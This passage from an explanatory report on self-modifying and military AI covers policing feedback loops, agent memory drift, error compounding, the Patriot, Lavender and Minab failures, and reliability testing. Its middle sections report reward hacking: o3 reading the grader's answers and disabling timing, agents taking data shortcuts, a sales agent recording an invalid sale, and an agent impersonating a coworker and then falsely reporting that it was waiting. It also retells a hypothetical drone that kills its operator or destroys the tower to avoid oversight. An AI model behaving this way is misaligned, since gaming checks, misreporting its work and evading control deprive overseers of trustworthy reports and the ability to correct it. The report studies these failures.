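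Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. The odds that a new ball is for B are then bq/(ap), or 1.1 times b/a, the ratio of B balls to A balls already in the urn. B's share therefore keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100%, although B would get only about 52% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime.

This proof concerns the very long run. If each district starts with one ball and the crime rates are this similar, B's balls will typically outnumber A's by ten to one only once there are about a hundred billion balls, which at one patrol a day would take more than two billion years. In any realistic period, luck would matter more than the one-point difference in crime. But patrols concentrate much faster when the rates differ more and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California,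 using estimates of drug use and giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on one district, which should have received 57% of them.

Their correction adds a second draw. After the patrol finds a crime, somebody draws another ball, and the new ball goes in only if this one is for the other district. The chance of adding a ball for A becomes

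a/(a+b) × p × b/(a+b)

and for B it becomes

b/(a+b) × q × a/(a+b)

These differ only in p and q, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates, and the urn settles at the right split. In effect, if 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes those patrols find. A police department could apply this filter to its data without changing the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial product, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio but remained noisy.

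Residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports weaken the loop, but they don't remove it. The correction also assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rates. Discovery and reporting can both vary by neighbourhood, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may then fail.

An army that sends its drones wherever they found vehicles last week has the same problem. Ukraine's Delta system also takes in reports from civilians, which don't depend on where the drones flew.

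An agent with a memory can create a similar loop without any change to its parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such an agent saves actions that received good feedback, then retrieves the ones that look most relevant to a new task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from its own work over three rounds. The share of harmful requests it refused in a safety test fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% when it was given the strategies.

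In another experiment, the researchers gave leading models a history of past cases and the feedback on each. In more than 60% of new cases, models such as GPT-5 repeated what had scored well in ways that harmed the user or the business, for example by offering refunds nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote these histories by hand to encourage this behavior, so the figure shows that models are susceptible to it but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

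### Objectives with loopholes

Training improves whatever the score measures, which may not be what the designers wanted. The best-known military example is a story about a rogue drone, though the events in it never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). The drone's task was to destroy missile sites, with a human giving final approval, according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. In the story, the drone killed its operator for withholding that approval. PolitiFact reports that in Hamilton's account, after further training not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

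Many people took this for a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that it was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

The story's logic is still sound, and some invented numbers illustrate it. Suppose the drone scores 10 points per missile site, there are 20 sites, and the operator refuses six strikes.

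- If the drone obeys, it scores 140.
- If it kills the operator and attacks every site, it scores 200.
- If the designers add a penalty of 100 points for killing the operator, that plan scores only 100, so obeying is better again.
- If it destroys the tower instead and the software treats silence as permission, it scores 200, because nobody thought to penalise that.

A drone could learn this in training only if the simulator let it attack its own side's people and towers and it tried this often enough to discover the benefit. The thought experiment is therefore no evidence of how likely such behaviour is.

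There is plenty of evidence of this behaviour, called reward hacking or specification gaming, in language-model agents, mostly on programming tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives examples from its tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a function needed to time the work. o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set where it could read the whole scoring program. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them.

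In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in data. In one task, an agent had to predict a number for each of many users, and the same users appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could work out a general formula, or it could look up and average each user's earlier numbers, which gives a better public score but is useless for new users. Across three such tasks, seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs overall, 60.2% without any warning and 54.0% with an explicit rule against such shortcuts. One could defend the lookup in the unwarned runs, since the instructions asked for a high score and did not mention new users, but it is much harder to defend under the explicit rule.

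*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every case, the later version exploited loopholes in its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. In one test, a sales agent that was short of its quota could reach it by recording an invalid sale.

More capable models don't always cheat more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and two Claude models with a rate of zero completed more than 86% of the tasks. Yet a later Claude model, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in BaitBench, at 76%. How often a model cheats depends a lot on which shortcuts are available, so a clean result on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how it would behave in a headquarters.

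Loopholes in how a system is scored matter more when the system can change itself, because a change that exploits one raises the score and so tends to be kept. This happened with a self-rewriting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Suppose a planning agent keeps whatever changes lead officers to accept more of its plans. It could get more plans accepted by planning better, or by leaving out the risks that make officers hesitate.

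### Errors over many steps

An agent must be extremely reliable at each step to complete a long task without an error. If it performs each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. That chance falls below one half at 69 steps. To complete 50 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent would have to make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

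The assumption that errors are independent fails in several ways. For example, errors may share a cause. Suppose half of all missions are easy and have no errors, while the other half take place in fog, where each step is 98% reliable. The average is still 99% per step, but 68% of missions now succeed, compared with 60% if errors were independent. In fog, only 36% succeed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the text they work from. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. If the agent repairs half its errors before they do damage, however, its chance of success over 50 steps rises to about 78%.

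The error rate may also change as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, so their chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. Ord later concluded that the rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual graphs of success against task length cannot establish that the rate falls, because the overall rate can drop even when the rate on each task stays the same. In the fog example, the overall error rate drops from 1% to about 0.5% per step after 50 steps because most of the missions still running are easy ones.

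Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of such runs suggests that for five leading models the risk may rise during a task, but this depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to correlation between errors. Correlation alone would raise the share of missions without errors, as the fog example shows, so a rising error rate seems a better explanation.

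In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how errors persist by having Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover.

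Wang and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which an agent had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The same arithmetic applies to a series of self-modifications. If each change has a 99% chance of being harmless, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 changes does harm. An error in a convoy plan affects that convoy, but a harmful change affects every later task until somebody finds it. Harm can also build up gradually. Shao and colleagues let language models train on tasks the models had generated themselves, and tested them every ten steps. The models' safety scores drifted downwards over 200 steps.

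### Rice's theorem and the Gödel machine

A system could check each change before making it, but no checker can be perfect. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can always tell correctly whether another program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "never orders an attack outside the assigned area". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and, if P finishes, orders an attack outside the area. The new program has the property exactly when P runs forever. The checker could then be used to determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

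Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that must prove a change to its own code useful before making it. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms, statements it takes as given, about its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the score it should maximise. The search continues until it finds a rewrite and a proof that switching now will give a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't simply take the first small gain. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

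A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. It will always miss some, because, as Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A bigger practical problem is that engineers can describe a processor exactly, but nobody can write accurate axioms for an enemy commander, and a proof from false axioms doesn't show that a change will help. The proof also shows only that a change will raise the machine's score, not that the change is safe. A Gödel machine with the rogue drone's scoring rule would destroy the tower as soon as it had proved that this earned more points.

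Neither result rules out checking a restricted class of changes. Rice's theorem excludes a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". A system can reject the changes that get this answer, along with those that fail the check. It will lose some good changes this way, as the Gödel machine does, but it can still use those it can prove are good.

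Engineers can also allow only changes that are easy to check. Suppose a controller multiplies an error by a gain to decide how far to move a control surface. The software limits the error to 10 degrees, and the controller can change its own gain only between 0.5 and 2. Multiplying the two maximums proves that no version of the controller can command more than 20 degrees. Engineers need a separate proof that the aircraft stays stable at every gain in the range. Another option is a run-time monitor, which checks each command instead of the program.

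The easiest changes to check are mostly modest. Changes to the code that ranks targets are much harder to restrict, because nobody has a formula for a correct ranking to check a new version against.

### When adaptation makes a system safer

A system whose software is frozen can still perform worse when its surroundings change. A frozen detector may get worse every week as the enemy changes its camouflage, and a fixed flight controller may be wrong for an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing. In NASA's F-15 tests, learning restored almost all the stability margin that a simulated failure had removed, so the controller that changed itself was safer for that aircraft.

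It worked because engineers had dealt with most of the problems above. The network could not change its objective, and the aircraft's response showed almost at once whether a correction had helped. If the network failed, a conventional controller could take over. But when an adaptive controller's only signal is misleading, the aircraft can be lost, as the X-15 was.

A target detector that learns in flight has few of these advantages, mainly because it gets no quick signal that a label was wrong. It might train on its own confident guesses, but that would reinforce any that were wrong. The argument from damaged aircraft therefore supports adaptation in flight control, but gives very little support to a weapon that changes how it identifies targets. It is usually safer to retrain detectors on the ground, where people can label the images and test for forgetting before releasing the new version.

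Agents at a headquarters are a harder case because much of their value comes from what they remember. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. If its operators let its memory accumulate, the agent passes on its own inferences mixed with real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart.

The same difficulty arises when an agent changes its priorities. It may move a bridge to the top of a list because new intelligence shows enemy tanks approaching it, or because it has misread the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues point out that the output looks the same in both cases, and that testers have no standard measure for telling useful adaptation from a drifting goal.

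## What has gone wrong in military use, and could operators have stopped it?

The best-documented failures of military AI systems involve software that did not change itself. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender had marked for attack. In February 2026, in the Iranian town of Minab, American missiles hit a school that US targeting records still listed as a military site. In each case, people had the authority to stop the attack.

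### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a missile from a US Patriot battery hit a British Tornado that was beginning its descent into Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, which the rules allowed in self-defence.

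The software applied fixed criteria, such as the object's flight profile. These were very broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board also found several problems outside the classification software:

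- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic.
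- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

The crew could probably have prevented the shootdown by waiting. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

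On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the published summary of the investigation took more than 20 months to appear. Investigators found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the summary did not explain how, or why the batteries had made the mistake, which makes it much harder to judge whether the operators could have saved White.

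Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, examined how the Army had got into this position. During the invasion, American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

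Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions others made years earlier. As engineers automated more of Patriot, its crews gradually went from controlling the weapon by hand to supervising an automatic system. The Army kept training them mainly through routine drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley's team recommended that soldiers, not the software, make the final firing decisions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also wanted training to include confusing situations and surprises.

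### Lavender's target lists in Gaza

Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 people.

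The program reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Its developers' data also included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024), which could teach a model to treat rescue work as a sign of militancy. Users could change the score above which a person counted as a suspect, as two researchers explain in an interview by Kurz (2026), *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*.

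One officer told Abraham that they usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a marking. It often bombed targets at home at night, when their families were there. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the targets so that the army could attack once they had entered the house.

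The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure that came from random sampling by the intelligence unit, according to Ynet. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it, and this does not count the relatives who lived with them. Checking the target's sex would catch only the errors in which the program had marked a woman, so it would miss cases where a militant had passed his phone to another man, a source of error that an officer described in testimony reported by Common Dreams.

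Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so five officers could do it in a working week. At 20 minutes each, they would need more than a year. One officer said in testimony quoted by Ynet that officers were under pressure to supply more targets.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. The army's rules require an analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to decide whether to attack after assessing the expected harm to civilians. They do not allow Lavender's output to be the only basis for a decision. The army calls reports that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

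The two accounts of who decides conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An officer who approved a target after 20 seconds would still have formally identified it. The army's statement omits the typical review time and the share of Lavender's suggestions that analysts rejected, which would settle much of the dispute. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

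People chose the policy of attacking junior suspects in their homes, and it would have killed relatives even if everyone on the list had been a militant. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped by producing targets very quickly and by making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

### The school at Minab

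On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still listed it as a Guard facility.

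Those records were many years out of date. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Before the war, staff entered the site into Palantir's Maven software along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. They said some staff at Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and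 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The Pentagon had also removed people who might have noticed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of its teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials could not say whether one would have revealed the error.

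Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human analysts. They say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the compound at Minab was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years. Human reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see anything odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

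Albergotti's sources and the officials in the inquiry agree that people left the wrong entry in the database, but they differ on whether reliance on Maven then made the error less likely to be caught. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and a poor source on this war.

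After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function has already found some anomalies. This makes it more plausible that software could have caught the error at Minab, but it does not show that Maven caused the error.

The staff who prepared this strike had days for the final review, compared with the Patriot crew's one minute, and the military had had years to correct the database. An abort command would have helped only if somebody had questioned the target while the missiles were in the air.

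*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November 2026. Officials had told the Los Angeles Times in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. United Nations investigators concluded that month that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

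### What caused each failure

Several causes combined in each case, and some of them remain uncertain.

| Case | Fixed software | Wrong or old data | Human reliance on the software | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad | No identification reply; codes missing | Crew trained to trust the system | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Took the jet for a missile | Not published | Likely, on Hawley's analysis | None reported |
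| Lavender, from 2023 | Marked people by resemblance, which the army disputes | Phones that had changed hands | Reported by officers, denied by the army | None reported |
| Minab, 2026 | Role disputed | School listed as a military site | Reported by officials in the inquiry | None reported |

None of these cases, and none of the known accounts of Russia's self-targeting drones, involves a weapon that changed its own programming. The closest recorded accident is probably the loss of X-15-3, a research aircraft whose controller adjusted only its own gains.

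Lavender may have changed too little. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If it had none, the program could have repeated the same error for everyone whose data fit the same pattern. The army says it regularly updates and verifies the database, but new data about a person does not correct a faulty rule for interpreting that data.

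Fixed software also makes an accident easier to investigate. The British board could examine the criteria that led to the Tornado being misclassified because they were still the same after the crash. If the software had been rewriting its criteria, investigators would have needed a record of every change up to the moment the crew fired.

### Automation bias and the time to intervene

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as those who shot down the Tornado did. It can also lead them to assume that everything is fine because no warning has appeared, as the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence seem to have done. A missing warning is particularly hard to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check.

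Even conscientious people can easily acquire the habit. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A careful half-hour check finds eight of them, and a quick look finds two. The careful reviewer approves two wrong targets and the quick one approves eight, so more than 99% of approvals are correct either way. Someone who switches from careful checks to quick ones will hardly notice a difference, especially if nobody investigates what the strikes hit.

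In an experiment that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, volunteers in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then identified an unmarked image from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The experiment shows that people can defer to random advice, but the volunteers were not trained crews and the task was deliberately difficult, so the figures don't predict how a Patriot crew would behave.

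Even a sceptical operator needs time to stop a wrong attack. They have to notice that something is odd, check it, decide what to do and send the command before the weapon hits. The Patriot crew had one minute for this and no direct link to headquarters. Training could have made them more suspicious of the symbol, but they would still have lacked the full picture of the airspace.

In the war with Iran, the main pressure was the number of targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many targets beforehand and worked in parallel, so this average is not the time each target received. Twenty teams working around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target. But a single commander who had to approve every strike that day would have about 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

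After the cuts at Central Command, the one remaining specialist in civilian harm would have had 43 seconds per target to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift. The original team of ten would have had about seven minutes per target, which might be enough to look at a recent satellite image. Both would have had longer if the review had started weeks before the war.

Planning agents may reduce this time further. Richard and colleagues argue that agents give operators less time to intervene, make it harder for them to understand what a system is doing and add to the work of supervision. If one agent hands tasks directly to another, an error can spread before a person sees its first effect. The researchers did not test these claims on operators, and they leave how to measure good supervision to later research.

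### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which describes how the US armed forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, and the doctrine is not public. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the text, a new chapter on future targeting describes an expected move from people initiating each action to AI initiating it while people monitor.

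Having officers stop strikes rather than approve them would change what happens if nobody responds. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes in an hour and the officer on duty has time to examine 30. If each strike needs the officer's approval, the other 70 do not happen, but if the system carries out every strike the officer does not stop, they happen without review. An officer with the same skill and the same screen would then protect far fewer people from the system's mistakes.

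Defensive guns such as Phalanx already fire without separate approval for each target, because missiles arrive too fast. A list of buildings in a foreign town is different because the buildings don't move, so there is time to approve each one. The published account does not show whether the doctrine distinguishes between these situations.

The document also warns the military against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them. It has more on reducing civilian harm than the previous version, from September 2024. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a process that had taken several years. It is unclear whether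 the text includes any lessons from Minab.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the reply is about present systems and the new chapter is about future ones. How much human control the reply promises also depends on which decisions count as critical. At Minab, approving the strike clearly counted. Removing a site from consideration, or deciding that the intelligence on it is recent enough, might not count, although either decision could determine whether a school stays on the list.

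### People also misidentify targets

Armed forces made fatal mistakes long before they had this software. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

On 23 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines near Nasiriyah in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications and a changing battle plan among the causes. Investigators concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. In August 2021 American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

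People and automation can also fail together. New Lines Magazine recounts how, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi missile. Both of the jet's crew survived. The Patriot cases had involved the same kind of mistake more than twenty years earlier, and the Gettysburg's crew had modern equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown, and a near miss with another jet, to many problems, some of them systemic.

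AI could prevent some of these errors. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school at Minab, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software could compare every entry on a target list with public maps and recent satellite images, which people rarely have time to do. This would slow down doubtful attacks instead of producing more of them. Several targeting experts suggested something similar to Bloomberg, with a person reviewing anything the software flagged.

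The public record cannot show whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Patriot's two errors in 11 engagements are a rate of 18%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to about 50%. The 18% also excludes the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked but did not fire at. Lavender's reported 10% error rate has no human error rate to compare it with. If analysts checked the sample using the same intelligence as the program, the 10% may also measure how often they disagreed with the program more than how often it was wrong.

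A fair comparison would need the following data:

- the decisions of people working alone, software working alone and people using the software, all on the same sample of possible targets and with the same time limit
- the true identity of each target, from evidence that neither the people nor the software had used
- the number of real threats that each group missed, as well as the number of wrong attacks
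- every case in which an operator overruled the software, and how often the operator was right.

Armed forces could collect much of this without putting anyone at risk by running the software on old cases whose outcomes they know. They would still need to investigate new strikes, because old cases become less representative as an enemy changes its methods.

The comparison would also have to include the number of attacks. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 200 targets and get 2% wrong, or four. If software halves the error rate to 1% but lets the same analysts approve 1,000 targets, they will get ten wrong. A military could then truthfully report that it had halved its error rate, even though it had attacked more than twice as many wrong targets.

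Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from nobody checking the result afterwards, not from whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had questioned, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistake faster. He said militaries rarely ask for functions that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

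## How are military AI systems tested, and what can the tests show?

Engineers usually test a military AI system in stages, starting with a single model on stored pictures and ending with the whole system in the field. The later stages resemble combat more closely but cost much more, so testers can run far fewer trials. A perception model can label 10,000 pictures in minutes, while a team may need months to fly 20 sorties.

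### From stored pictures to the test range

The cheapest test uses held-out data, the labelled pictures that developers kept out of training. Developers often report the result as one number, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model finds 1,800 of the 2,000 launchers in its test pictures, or 90%. Only 40 of the launchers stand in snow, and it finds 22 of those, or 55%. If it had found none of the 40, its overall score would still be 89%. Testers therefore need a separate result for each kind of weather, background and target. Even then, the held-out pictures usually come from the same cameras and places as the training pictures, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the model will work in a country where nobody has collected pictures.

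Simulation lets testers run the perception model, tracker and planner together, including in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. It also allows far more trials than live testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by then, and about 500 times as many in simulation. But a simulator contains only the effects its programmers put in. If they leave out the way a burning vehicle blinds an infrared camera, a drone could succeed in many simulated attacks and still fail in a real one. Testers can check the simulator by recreating past flights in it and comparing the results, but only for conditions in which the drone has already flown.

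On a test range, a real aircraft flies against real vehicles, decoys and jammers. These trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a lens that fogs up or a radio that interferes with the satellite receiver. They still differ from war because the people playing the enemy follow safety rules and no civilians are driving through the target area.

The Pentagon's rules for weapon testing also omit four practices that leading companies use: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, keeping a detailed digital copy of the product, and collecting feedback from users throughout. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported these omissions and made 13 recommendations, as summarised in Jamison (2025), *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*.

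In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The team might put netting over a lorry, send false satellite signals or plant an instruction in a document that an agent will read. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of incoming text does not make it safe, because a planted instruction can be correctly formatted.

Any weakness the team finds is useful, but finding none is hard to interpret, because a better team or another month might have found one. An enemy will also repeat whatever works, so the failure rate in ordinary trials is a poor guide to the failure rate in combat. A flaw that affects one picture in 100,000 on an ordinary day could appear in every attack once the enemy knows how to trigger it.

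### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, testers look for the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

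p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 820 years |

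A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 would then need around 4,700 trials.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the 95% means a perfect record would occur at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance, testers need a Bayesian method, which also takes into account how likely each failure rate seemed before the trials.

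Militaries often run far too few flight tests to support strong claims. Human pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the X-62A's dogfights. Even if all 21 flights in that series counted as independent trials, that record would rule out only disconnection rates above about one in seven flights.

The rule also gives far too low a bound if the trials are not independent. Suppose 3,000 passes come from 30 flights, each with 100 passes over the same vehicles in the same light. If the passes on a flight tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

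The bound for any one condition depends on the number of trials in that condition. If only 60 of 3,000 independent trials took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is 3/60, or 5%. Unrecorded failures, such as missed launchers, make the calculated bound too low.

### Why a changed model cannot inherit the count

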